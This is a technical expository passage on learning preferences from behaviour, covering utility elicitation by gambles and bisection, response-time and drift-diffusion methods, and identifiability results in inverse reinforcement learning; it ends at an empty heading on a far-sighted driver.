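A single gamble can distinguish the two utility functions, which no budget could do. Offer the shopper two ounces of each drink for certain, or a gamble that yields four ounces of each with probability p and one ounce of each otherwise. If her utility is the square root of the product of the two amounts, she is indifferent at p = 1/3. If it is the logarithm, she is indifferent at p = 1/2. At p = 0.4 she takes the gamble in the first case and declines it in the second, even if her choices never vary.

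Health researchers use the standard gamble, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility made possible in the 1940s, to value illnesses on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). They ask someone to choose between living with a chronic illness and taking a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills immediately. A related method, the time trade-off, uses lifespan instead of risk. If someone considers eight years in full health as good as ten with the illness, the illness has a value of 0.8.

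Few people can state their indifference point, so interviewers usually search for it with a series of choices. Bisection, which puts each offer in the middle of the remaining range, needs the fewest choices. For example, the tea drinker who can barely drink coffee had utilities of 0 for water, 0.1 for coffee and 1 for tea. She again chooses between coffee for certain and a gamble on tea or water.

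| Question | Probability of tea | Choice | Remaining range for coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | gamble | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | gamble | 0 to 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | gamble | 0 to 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | coffee | 0.0625 to 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0938 | coffee | 0.0938 to 0.125 |
| 6 | 0.1094 | gamble | 0.0938 to 0.1094 |
| 7 | 0.1016 | gamble | 0.0938 to 0.1016 |
| 8 | 0.0977 | coffee | 0.0977 to 0.1016 |
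| 9 | 0.0996 | coffee | 0.0996 to 0.1016 |
| 10 | 0.1006 | gamble | 0.0996 to 0.1006 |

Ten answers leave a range 1/1024 as wide as the original. If the observer initially thought every value between 0 and 1 was equally likely, he learned one bit from each answer, ten in all. He could have learned at most one bit by offering her plain tea against plain coffee, however many times he repeated the offer.

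Bisection works best with someone who chooses consistently, because it never rechecks an answer. Suppose the tea drinker follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 10. On the second question the gamble is worth 0.15 more than the coffee, so she mistakenly takes the coffee 18% of the time. When she does, the search stays between 0.25 and 0.5 and can never reach 0.1. With β = 1,000 she almost never errs until the probability of tea is within a few thousandths of 0.1, and a mistake then barely changes the estimate.

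The advantage is large even for an observer who repeats questions and averages the answers. The Fisher information about a fixed gap shrinks as choices become more consistent, but at the indifference point the agent chooses each option half the time regardless of β, and each choice provides Fisher information of β²/4. Once the observer has roughly located that point, estimating the value of coffee with a standard error of 0.001 takes at least 40,000 choices at β = 10 and at least four at β = 1,000.

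Economists often ask all the questions at once, in a multiple price list. The best-known version, published by Charles Holt and Susan Laury in 2002, has ten rows. In each row, a person chooses between a safer lottery that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. Both lotteries have the same probability of paying the higher prize, which rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. Someone who cares only about average winnings takes the safer lottery in the first four rows and the riskier one from then on. If utility is x^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), where x is the amount of money and ρ is risk aversion, a person who switches after six rows has a ρ between about 0.41 and 0.68. The list locates the switch only to within one row, whereas ten bisection questions could locate it among 1,024 possibilities.

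Both methods rely on people treating a stated probability of 10% as 10%. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, avoid this by comparing gambles with one another. Suppose a person gives an event some weight w, whatever its true probability, and is indifferent between two gambles. One pays $100 if the event occurs and $20 otherwise, and the other pays $150 if it occurs and $10 otherwise. Her indifference implies that

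w × [u(150) − u(100)] = (1 − w) × [u(20) − u(10)].

The observer now replaces the $100 with $150 and raises the original $150 until she is indifferent again, say at $220. The right-hand side hasn't changed, so the step from $150 to $220 must be worth as much to her as the step from $100 to $150. The weight w cancels, so the observer can find two equal gaps in utility without knowing what she thinks the chances are, though this takes a few more questions.

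Even so, tasks of this kind have predicted people's later choices poorly. *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2023) reviews evidence that a person's measured risk preferences differ between tasks, and often between repetitions of the same task. In a comparison by Garagnani, several established tasks predicted new choices no better than the assumption that everyone maximises average winnings.

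### Options with several attributes

The same search works when options differ in more than one respect. Suppose a tenant values each flat as a weighted sum of its rent, commute and size. In hundreds of dollars of monthly rent, a commute ten minutes shorter is worth c to her, and ten more square metres are worth s. If she pays $100 more a month for a flat that is ten minutes closer and otherwise the same, c is at least 1. If she then refuses to pay $200 more a month for a flat that is ten minutes closer and ten square metres larger, c + s is at most 2.

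Each pair of flats defines a line through the possible combinations of c and s, and her choice shows which side of the line she is on. With more attributes, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and the set of weightings on one side is called a half-space. If an observer can always find a pair whose line halves the remaining area, ten choices shrink that area to 1/1024 of its original size. This narrows each of the two unknowns to only about 1/32 of its range, and narrowing both to 1/1024 takes about twenty choices. Offering the same pair again rules out nothing more, because the line is the same.

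Once the observer knows c and s, he can compute the gap in value between any two flats in dollars of rent, even for pairs that would never make her hesitate. If the menus vary, he therefore doesn't have to wait for occasional exceptions, as he would if she always chose between the same two flats. His estimates depend on the weighted sum being an accurate description of her values. If she needs a third bedroom but has no use for a fourth, he will misjudge large flats by using a single weight for floor space.

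Menus close to indifference are harder to find when the observer doesn't yet know the weights. Li, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, simulated an interactive system that learns someone's weights from noisy choices between pairs of options. When the system used the true weights to pick close pairs, it found the person's favourite option more reliably, except when preferences were very strong. In simulations based on three sets of human data, the system had to estimate which pairs were close, and close pairs took up more of a limited time budget. Favouring close pairs then did worse than ignoring closeness.

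### When there is no indifference point

All these methods assume that some exchange would leave the person indifferent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern made this an axiom, called continuity. For any three outcomes in order of preference, some gamble between the best and the worst must be exactly as good as the middle one.

People with lexicographic preferences violate it. They rank options by one attribute and look at another only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letters before their second. Suppose someone always prefers the longer life and considers her health only when two lives are equally long. She would not give up a single day for any improvement in health, so she has no indifference point in a time trade-off. If both attributes can vary continuously, no utility function can represent her preferences.

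A search that assumes an indifference point will return one even if none exists. If someone refuses ten times to give up any of her lifetime, bisection puts the value of living with the illness between 1023/1024 and 1. She would give the same ten answers whether she hardly minded being ill or minded very much but wouldn't trade life for anything, so the observer can't tell which is true.

When people choose consistently, researchers have to ask them for their reasons. For example, in *The effect of the medicine administration route on health-related quality of life*, a survey about schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, interviewers used bisection from a starting value of 0.6 with four or five trade-offs, and screened the reasons of respondents who gave up none of their lifespan or nearly all of it.

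Absolute rules can also distort the standard gamble. *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment* describes a patient whose rule against suicide might stop her from considering any treatment with a 50% chance of immediate death. An interviewer would record her as extremely averse to risk, although she might readily take ordinary risks.

### Answers that depend on the search

Even when an indifference point exists, its location can depend on the method used to find it. In *The effect of search procedures on utility elicitations*, Lenert, Cher and Goldstein (1998) randomly assigned healthy paid volunteers to one of two computer programs. Both programs described the same health states caused by Gaucher's disease, a hereditary disorder, and both used the standard gamble and the time trade-off. They differed only in the order of the offers. One used titration, which moves the offer step by step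 in one direction until the answer changes. The other used "ping-pong", which alternates between high and low offers and closes in from both sides.

Average values were 0.10 to 0.15 higher with titration, on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether volunteers answered by standard gamble or time trade-off also made a difference, so the same illness could score up to 0.28 higher under one combination than under another. The effect of the search method persisted when the volunteers repeated the task in the second and third weeks. Random mistakes would have averaged out, and the two groups' answers should have converged if the volunteers had fixed underlying values. Lenert and colleagues suggest that the process of asking heavily influences the values and may even create them.

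Less drastic explanations may account for part of the gap. People may anchor on the first offer they see. *Time trade-off*, a review of these methods, adds that the number of questions in a titration depends on the answers, so respondents may answer strategically to finish sooner. Bisection avoids that incentive because its length is fixed, but it still needs a first offer, which people may anchor on.

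A consistent respondent can give a precise answer that a different procedure would not reproduce. Ten bisection questions measure the answer to within about 0.001, but changing the search procedure moved the average by about 0.1. Before using such a number elsewhere, an observer should check whether asking the questions in a different order gives the same result.

### Response times

How long a person takes to choose is also evidence, and it can vary even when her choices don't. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, start from the problem that if someone chooses repeatedly between two options and takes each at least occasionally, her choices alone can't show even which option she values more on average, unless the observer makes assumptions about the noise.

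In one example, a person chooses between $1 for certain and a 1/20 chance of $20. Her attitude to risk changes from one occasion to the next. On 60% of occasions she modestly prefers the dollar and takes it. On the others she can like the gamble much more than the dollar, and the gamble's average utility over all occasions is slightly higher than the dollar's. An observer who assumed that noise was symmetric would conclude that she prefers the dollar.

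To detect such cases, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that people choose faster when the momentary difference in utility between the options is larger. Nothing else about the relationship needs to be known. Let p be the probability that she takes x rather than y, and let Fx(t) and Fy(t) be the fractions of her choices of x and of y that take no longer than t. Her behaviour reveals a preference for x if

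(1 − p) × Fy(t) ≤ p × Fx(t) for every t.

In other words, whatever deadline the observer sets, she has taken x within it at least as often as y. If y were better on average even though she takes it less often, she would sometimes have to prefer it by a wide margin, and those choices would be quick. The condition rules this out. In the lottery example, the fastest choices are all for the gamble, so the observer can't conclude that she prefers the dollar, which would be wrong. He also can't conclude that she prefers the gamble, because she takes it less than half the time.

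An agent who chooses tea 999 times in 1,000 meets the condition unless her rare choices of coffee are far faster than almost all her choices of tea. Her order of preference was hardly in doubt, however. Another result in the same work concerns the strength of her preference and, unlike the first, requires symmetric noise. With such noise, the momentary difference in value between the options exceeds the true difference exactly half the time, and those are her fastest choices. If she chooses the favoured option with probability p, the observer therefore finds the time within which she makes a fraction 1/(2p) of those choices. A shorter time means a larger difference in value. At p = 0.6, this is the time within which she makes 83% of her choices of the favoured option, and at p = 0.999 it is almost exactly the median time for those choices.

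For a near-deterministic chooser, median response times are enough to rank the gaps in value between options. If she picks tea over water faster than tea over coffee, the gap between tea and water is larger, so coffee must be better than water. The observer can learn this without offering her coffee against water, even if she picks tea every time.

The method has predicted human choices fairly well. It predicted 81% of held-back decisions in a set of snack choices. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani applied it to two sets of choices between lotteries and predicted 76% and 72% of held-back decisions. The standard methods they tried, which fit a particular utility function and noise distribution, predicted at most 60% and 59%. The advantage disappeared when they used a version of the method that predicts choice frequencies and assumes that the noise has the same form for every pair. Both datasets contained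 many repetitions of the same choices with reliable timing, which an observer outside the laboratory seldom has.

### The drift-diffusion model

To measure the size of a gap, the observer needs a specific model of how people decide. In the drift-diffusion model, evidence starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at a rate μ, which equals the gap in value. Random fluctuations push it up and down on the way, and the person chooses when the evidence reaches an upper bound a or a lower bound −a. The probability of taking the better option and the mean decision time are

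P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2aμ)) and T = (a/μ) × tanh(aμ).

The choice probability is the Boltzmann rule for two options, with β = 2a. The table uses bounds of ±1. Its last two columns show how many decisions an observer who knows the bounds must see to estimate the gap with a standard error of 10%.

| Drift (gap in value) | Probability of better option | Mean decision time | Decisions needed from choices alone | Decisions needed with exact times |
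|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.76 | 240 | 130 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.48 | 350 | 52 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.25 | 4,700 | 25 |
| 8 | 0.9999999 | 0.125 | 3.5 million | 13 |

Doubling the drift from 2 to 4 barely changes the choice probability, but it halves the mean decision time. If the observer scores a choice of the better option as 1 and a choice of the other as −1, the gap equals the average score divided by the mean time. For someone who always chooses the better option, the average score is 1, so the gap is 1 divided by the mean time.

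Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, prove a general version of this for options with several attributes. When an observer estimates the weights from choices alone, the variance of the estimate grows exponentially with the size of the weights, but it grows only linearly when the observer also uses response times. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the same model for a system that has to adapt to new people from a few examples. It proves that the system can't always do so from binary choices alone, and that adding response times removes this limitation.

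These results assume that the observer can interpret the times, which is difficult partly because people differ in caution. Someone with a drift of 4 and bounds of ±2 takes 0.50 units of time on average, almost the same as someone with a drift of 2 and bounds of ±1. The mean time therefore measures the gap in value only relative to the bounds, and comparing two people requires knowing how cautious each is. Comparisons within one person are safer, provided that her caution stays the same.

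The other difficulty is that every response time includes the time people take to read the options and press a key, which is about the same however strong the preference is. This matters most when preferences are very strong, because the decision itself is then so short. Doubling the drift from 8 to 16 shortens the decision by only 0.06 units, a difference that a distraction or a slow key press can easily hide.

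In a preference-learning study, Li and colleagues fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of human choices and response times, then simulated a system trying to find each participant's favourite option. The system made consistently fewer errors when it used decision times, and including the time spent on reading and key presses made little difference. But the simulated participants followed the model by construction, so the test shows how useful decision times would be if people behaved as the model assumes.

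In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) also tried response times from real annotators. Their method assumes only that within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator, a faster choice indicates a stronger preference. With simulated times, it needed only 61 to 83% as much data to match a method that used choices alone. They then applied it to MultiPref, a collection of 227 crowdworkers' judgements of language model responses, but the response times were not a useful signal of preference strength. The annotators had also been rating and justifying their choices, and Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that this extra work obscured the time they spent choosing.

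Agreement among annotators worked better on the same data. When the method treated comparisons on which all four annotators agreed as stronger preferences, accuracy on a separate benchmark rose by 3 percentage points. However, agreement measures variation between people, so four annotators who all slightly prefer a response agree as completely as four who all strongly prefer it.

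## An agent acting in a known environment

In the choices described so far, the agent immediately got what it chose. But a robot crossing a house to reach the garden takes many steps that matter only because of where they lead, so an observer has to judge each step together with its consequences. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, infers a reward function from such behaviour. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and learns behaviour from it.

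The observer usually knows the environment. This consists of the possible states (here, where the robot is), the actions available, and the transition rules, which give the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. He also assumes a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. The value of an action is then

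Q(s, a) = average over s′ of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where R is the reward and V(s′) is the value of being in s′. For an agent that always takes the best action, V(s) is the highest Q available in s.

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch trace the problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could work out the costs a controller minimises by watching it act optimally. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first formally treated the machine-learning version in 2000. They observed that any given policy is optimal under many reward functions, including one that is zero everywhere and so gives every policy the same total. Their method picked the reward function that separated the observed policy most clearly from its alternatives. This rule determines how strong the inferred preference is, since the behaviour would fit a much weaker preference equally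 well.

### Three actions and two rewards

The simplest environment has one state, to which the agent returns after every action, so its choice affects only the immediate reward. Suppose there are three actions, and the observer is considering the reward functions (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0, 0.9). An agent that always takes the best action takes the first one under either function, so the observer can't tell from its behaviour whether the second action is nearly as good as the first or worth nothing.

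An agent that follows the Boltzmann rule reveals more, depending on β.

| Rewards | Choice probabilities at β = 10 | Choice probabilities at β = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9, 0 | 73%, 27%, 0.003% | 99.995%, 0.005%, about 4 in 10⁴⁴ |
| 1, 0, 0.9 | 73%, 0.003%, 27% | 99.995%, about 4 in 10⁴⁴, 0.005% |

At β = 10, the agent takes an action other than the best one at least once in ten choices about 96% of the time, and that action is almost certainly the second-best. After a thousand choices, an observer who knows β also has a fair estimate of the gap in value between the two. The observer has probably never seen the agent take the remaining action, and so knows only that its value is much lower.

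At β = 100, the agent chooses the runner-up about once in 22,000 choices. An observer who watches a thousand choices has a 96% chance of seeing no exception, and needs to watch about 66,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The rewards are the same as before, so the runner-up is still just as close to the best option.

### What a policy leaves open

Suppose the observer somehow knows the policy exactly, including the probability of 4 in 10⁴⁴. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out what he could then conclude about three types of agent.

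An optimal agent takes only actions with the highest value. A Boltzmann-rational agent applies the Boltzmann rule to Q, but calculates Q as if it would act optimally from the next step on. A maximum-causal-entropy agent maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, so its objective is the average of

Σ γᵗ × [R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + H(π(· | sₜ)) / β],

where H is the entropy of its choice probabilities in state sₜ. The solution is again a Boltzmann rule, but with V(s) equal to (1/β) × log Σ exp(βQ(s, a)), which is the value that Pitis assigns to a menu. This agent takes its own future randomness into account. In an example from Skalse and Abate, it may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route on which it could miss a connection.

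For the two noisy agents, the exact policy determines the reward except for two kinds of change. One is potential shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and let

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

At each step, shaping subtracts the potential of the state the agent leaves and adds the discounted potential of the state it enters. Over a whole course of action these terms cancel, except for −Φ of the starting state, which the agent can't influence. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, whatever the transition rules.

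The other change is successor-state redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping its average the same:

average over s′ of R₁(s, a, s′) = average over s′ of R₂(s, a, s′).

Suppose a stiff door opens on half of the robot's attempts. A reward of 2 for getting through and 0 for failing has the same average as the reverse. Since the robot can choose only whether to try, it behaves the same way under both. Redistribution can also change the reward for impossible transitions by any amount.

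Neither change affects how any two policies compare in the same environment. An observer who knows a noisy agent's exact policy can therefore infer how the agent's reward ranks every possible policy, including those it would almost never follow. Assuming the wrong β changes the scale of the inferred reward but not this ranking. Skalse and Abate prove that any other mistaken assumption about the agent could make the ranking wrong.

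An optimal policy leaves far more open. Another reward R₂ has the same optimal actions whenever there is some function ψ that assigns a number to each state such that

average over s′ of [R₂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality for the optimal actions only. The observer can choose any ψ he likes, which becomes the new value of each state, and then lower the reward for every other action by any positive amount.

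With n states and k actions, there are nk average rewards to find. As Cao and colleagues point out, a noisy policy supplies n(k−1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. This leaves n rewards undetermined, one for each state. In a house with ten rooms and four actions in each, the noisy policy fixes 30 of the 40 unknowns. An optimal policy with one best action per room supplies only 30 inequalities, each putting one action below the best, so it fixes none of the unknowns.

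Skalse and Abate show that in every environment except one with a single state and two actions, an optimal policy can fail to determine the ranking of policies. In some cases it does determine the ranking. For example, an agent might have three actions in a single state and take every optimal action at least sometimes. If it takes the first two but never the third, then the first two are equally good and the third is worse, which completes the ranking. But if the agent breaks ties by always taking the same action, its choices fit even a reward of zero everywhere.

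The conclusions of these theorems are the same for β = 10 and β = 100, and change only when β is infinite. This difference is real if the observer knows every choice probability. But when the agent is nearly deterministic, an observer with a record of feasible length knows little more than the inequalities.

### One robot, three rewards

A robot moves between a kitchen and a garden. At each step it either stays or goes to the other place, and its moves always succeed. It is a maximum-causal-entropy agent with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. The three rewards in the table produce exactly the same choice probabilities.

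| Room and action | Probability | Stay reward | Entry reward | Log of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen: stay | 33% | 0 | 0 | −1.09 |
| Kitchen: go to garden | 67% | 0 | 18 | −0.41 |
| Garden: stay | 84% | 1 | −1 | −0.17 |
| Garden: go to kitchen | 16% | 0 | −20 | −1.86 |

Under the stay reward, the robot is rewarded for being in the garden. Under the entry reward, it is rewarded for arriving there, slightly penalized for being there and heavily penalized for leaving. The entry reward is the stay reward after potential shaping, with a potential of 20 for the garden and 0 for the kitchen.

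The last column contains the logarithms of the probabilities. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that the log of the policy is always a reward that fits the policy (for other values of β, the reward is the log divided by β). To see why, suppose that with this reward the future is worth zero in every state. The agent then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(log π(a | s)), which is π(a | s) itself. Because these probabilities add up to one, the value of each state is log 1 = 0, as supposed.

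Any policy that takes every action at least occasionally therefore fits an agent that cares nothing about the future and has a slight distaste for its usual actions and a strong one for all others. Cao and colleagues give a formula for every reward that fits:

R(s, a) = (1/β) × log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

The function v can assign any numbers to the states, and each v gives exactly one reward, under which v(s) is the agent's value of being in s. If v is zero everywhere, that reward is the log of the policy. The agent's behaviour contains no information about v, because each choice depends on the immediate reward plus the value of where the action leads, and the observer sees only the effect of the total. Cao and colleagues add that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly assume a short-sighted agent, which is equivalent to choosing a constant v.

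So it would be misleading to call any one of these rewards the robot's preferences. But van der Laan and colleagues prove that all the rewards that fit imply the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transition rules and the discount factor stay the same. For example, if the robot starts in the kitchen, going to the garden and staying there is worth 9 more than never leaving the kitchen under all three rewards. The observer can also predict what the robot would do in the same house if someone removed one of its options.

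To single out one reward, researchers add an assumption, usually that some reference action in each state has a known reward. The choice of assumption can greatly change the result. If the observer assumes that ending a step in the kitchen has zero reward, he recovers the stay reward. If he instead assumes that staying put has zero reward in either room, he gets a reward of 9 for entering the garden and −10 for leaving it. Both assumptions seem harmless, and he could not learn which is right by watching the robot in this house, however long he watched.

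### Changing the environment

The choice between these rewards matters when something changes. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that patterns in people's past decisions poorly predict the effects of a new policy, because people decide differently once the rules change. The next table shows how often the robot would go from the kitchen to the garden under each reward if its discount factor were different.

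| Reward | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay reward | 50% | 67% | 68% |
| Entry reward | almost 100% | 67% | 18% |
| Log of the policy | 67% | 67% | 67% |

A more patient robot with the entry reward mostly avoids the garden, because the small penalty for being there adds up over a longer future. A change in the transition rules can be just as disruptive. If someone repairs the stiff door, a robot with a reward of 2 for getting through receives it on every attempt, while a robot with a reward of 2 for failing never receives it.

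Skalse and Abate prove that the problem in these examples is general. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. If the transition rules change at all, even in one state, two rewards that fit the old behaviour can be at distance 1 in the new environment. The same is true if the discount factor changes, provided that actions affect what happens next. This is the worst case over all possible rewards, many of them contrived, so an observer with good reason to expect a simple reward may do much better.

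The disagreement is also an opportunity, because watching the agent in the changed environment rules out the rewards that predicted wrongly. Cao and colleagues show that two environments can be enough for a maximum-causal-entropy agent with known β and the same reward in both. Let the second environment have discount factor γ̃ and transition rules P̃. A reward that fits both policies can be uncertain only if there are functions w and w̃ that satisfy

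w(s) − γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ × Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′)

for every state and action. Constant functions always do, which is why the observer can never rule out adding the same amount to every reward. If they are the only solutions, he can recover everything else. In terms of linear algebra, the equations form a matrix with nk rows and 2n columns, and its rank must be 2n − 1.

The robot's matrix has four rows and four columns, and any two different discount factors give it the required rank of 3, but some pairs are much more useful than others. At γ = 0.99, a short recording would rule out the entry reward, but the observer would need to see the robot in the kitchen a few thousand times to distinguish the stay reward from the log of the policy, compared with a few dozen times at γ = 0. Cao and colleagues warn that when the equations are close to having other solutions, small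 errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward.

Prior knowledge about the reward can replace the second environment. If the observer knows that the reward depends only on the current state, one environment is enough, provided the actions differ sufficiently in where they lead. He can also test whether the reward has this form. In the robot's house, it would make the log-odds of going to the garden from the kitchen equal to the log-odds of staying in the garden. They are 0.69 and 1.69, so he can reject the assumption that the reward depends only on the state.

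Two environments are enough only if the observer can estimate the choice probabilities. At β = 10, the robot would stay in the kitchen about once in 8,000 visits and leave the garden about once in 180 million steps. A near-deterministic agent soon settles into its favourite part of the environment, so a single long recording contains almost no choices made anywhere else. The observer therefore has to keep putting the robot back in the kitchen, a difficulty that did not arise with repeated choices from one menu.

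An observer can learn more from such an agent by watching it in many environments. Cao and colleagues cite Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, who showed in 2016 that an optimal agent's behaviour in suitably chosen environments reveals its reward, except for the scale and zero point, if the reward depends only on the state.

The one-state example shows how this can work if each action's reward comes from its outcome. The observer changes the first action so that it produces its usual outcome with probability p and the third action's outcome otherwise. Under the rewards (1, 0.9, 0), an optimal agent switches to the second action when p falls below 0.9. Under (1, 0, 0.9), it keeps taking the first action at every p above 0. The observer can locate the switch by bisection, as in the standard gamble, but changes the environment at each step instead of asking a question.

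### Agents that discount differently

This all assumes that the observer knows the discount factor and that the agent discounts exponentially. People often seem to discount hyperbolically instead, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k is positive. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the consequences with a gym membership. The rewards are −1 for buying it, −16 for exercising, and 30 for enjoying the results one step later. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so the agent buys the membership. After that, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent goes home instead.

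Only exponential discounting rules out such reversals. For other agents it isn't even clear which policy counts as optimal, since the plan that is best today may not be best tomorrow. Skalse and Abate define three versions of the Boltzmann-rational agent that handle this in different ways. They prove that an observer generally can't learn enough about the reward from the behaviour of such agents to identify the optimal policy, even with unlimited data. With exponential discounting, he could at least identify it for the environment where he watched the agent. The two-environment theorem doesn't help, because it too assumes exponential discounting. An agent that fails to foresee its own reversals is also planning badly, and planning errors can themselves be informative.

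### How much data it takes

Several recent results concern observers who must estimate the policy from a limited number of recordings. In Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, the problem is to recover a reward that changes over time. Every reward that fits depends on the log of the policy, so they start by bounding the error in the log of each estimated probability. With n observed choices in a given state, the error is at most

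ε / (q − ε), where ε = √(log(2 / (1 − δ)) / (2n)),

with confidence δ. Here q is a lower limit on the probability of the action in question. The bound means nothing until ε is smaller than q. At 95% confidence, this takes about 1.8 million choices if q is 0.001, and bringing the error down to 0.1 takes about 220 million.

These figures overstate the data needed, because the inequality behind them doesn't account for how little the frequency of a rare action varies. As with repeated choices from one menu, about a hundred observations of the rare action are enough for a standard error of 0.1. The amount of data needed therefore grows in proportion to 1/q rather than 1/q², which is still exponential in β.

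Shehab and colleagues tested their method on a simulated agent in a grid of 25 cells, with five actions and 50 time steps. The reward changed five times during each run. The method found all five changes when given the exact policy. When it had to rely on recorded runs, it found an average of 1.1 changes with 200,000 runs and 3.5 with a million, and it found all five every time only with eight million. This agent was far from deterministic. The method needed so many runs largely because the policy could differ at every time step, so the observer had to estimate it separately for 1,250 combinations of cell and time.

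*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives a result that looks more encouraging for rewards that are weighted sums of d known features, such as distance travelled or energy used. It proves that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of recorded runs. It also shows that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors if the model is correct and the transitions are deterministic. Earlier guarantees for how well the recovered reward explains the behaviour improved only as 1/√n.

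The rate is the same for every finite β, but the units of error change with β. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give less weight to errors that barely affect the agent's behaviour. For a single choice between two options, where the only unknown is the gap in value and p is the probability of choosing the better option, the weight is βp(1−p). Dividing the weighted error by this weight gives an ordinary squared error of about 1/(nβ²p(1−p)), the same limit that Fisher information sets for repeated choices. Their guarantee also holds only when n exceeds some multiple of 1/(p(1−p)), and 1/(p(1−p)) is about 1,000 at p = 0.999 and a million at p = 0.999999.

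Van der Laan and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every action in every state has a probability above some fixed positive number, which their confidence intervals require. When they use a reference action to single out one reward, the formula for the uncertainty in the simplest case (γ = 0) involves dividing by the probability of that action. An observer who picks a reference action that the agent almost never takes can therefore expect very wide intervals, even if giving that action a reward of zero seems natural.

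## Demonstrators whose planning errors reveal more

An optimal agent reveals little about its reward because it behaves the same way under many different rewards. Planning errors may make an agent behave differently under each of those rewards. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated agents with known planning errors and measured how much an observer could learn about each agent's reward. Some errors made an agent more informative than perfect planning did, provided the observer knew exactly which error the agent was making.

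### Eight ways to plan badly

For a perfect planner, the Bellman equation sets the value of a state equal to the highest Q of any action available in it. An action's Q is the average, over possible next states, of the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Chan and colleagues created each planning error by changing one part of this equation.

| Planning error | What changes |
|---|---|
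| Boltzmann noise | The highest value becomes an average weighted by exp(β × value), and the agent chooses by the Boltzmann rule |
| Illusion of control | Each probability is raised to the power n and rescaled, so a large n makes the likeliest outcome seem certain |
| Optimism or pessimism | Each probability is multiplied by exp(ω × value of the outcome) and rescaled, so a positive ω makes good outcomes seem likelier |
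| Prospect bias | Large gains and losses are compressed, and losses are multiplied by a constant c |
| Extremal bias | The best moment counts, instead of the total |
| Myopic discounting | γ is too low |
| Short horizon | The agent plans only h steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | The agent discounts the near future steeply and the far future gently |

Only Boltzmann noise makes the agent's choices random. With any of the other seven errors, the agent always takes the action it wrongly considers best, so it is as deterministic as a perfect planner.

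Chan and colleagues generated 20 random environments with ten states and two actions, each of which could lead to two states. Three of the states each carried a reward with four possible values, giving 64 possible reward functions. The observer knew everything except the reward, watched 3, 15 or 30 steps, and updated exactly by Bayes' theorem. The observer's score was the log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true reward. If the observer starts out considering all 64 reward functions equally likely, the initial log loss is log 64, or 4.16 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

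With enough data, every error except prospect bias had at least one setting that made the agent more informative than a perfect planner, and the advantage grew with longer recordings. At 30 steps, the most informative agent was an optimist with ω = 3.16. Next came an agent with n = 0.1, which treats a 90% chance as about 55% (the opposite of an illusion of control), and then a Boltzmann agent with β = 10. These are the best settings of each error. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made the agent less informative than a perfect planner.

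In a small grid of ice with holes and two reward cells, planning errors can reveal what an agent values. A perfect planner detours around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether the smaller reward nearby is worth 1 or nothing. An agent that plans only five steps ahead goes for the nearby reward if it is worth 1, so its route reveals whether that reward is worth anything. In another part of the grid, a perfect planner backs away from a hole whichever reward is larger, but an optimistic agent risks the hole to head for the larger one, so its direction shows which one that is.

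### The far-sighted driver

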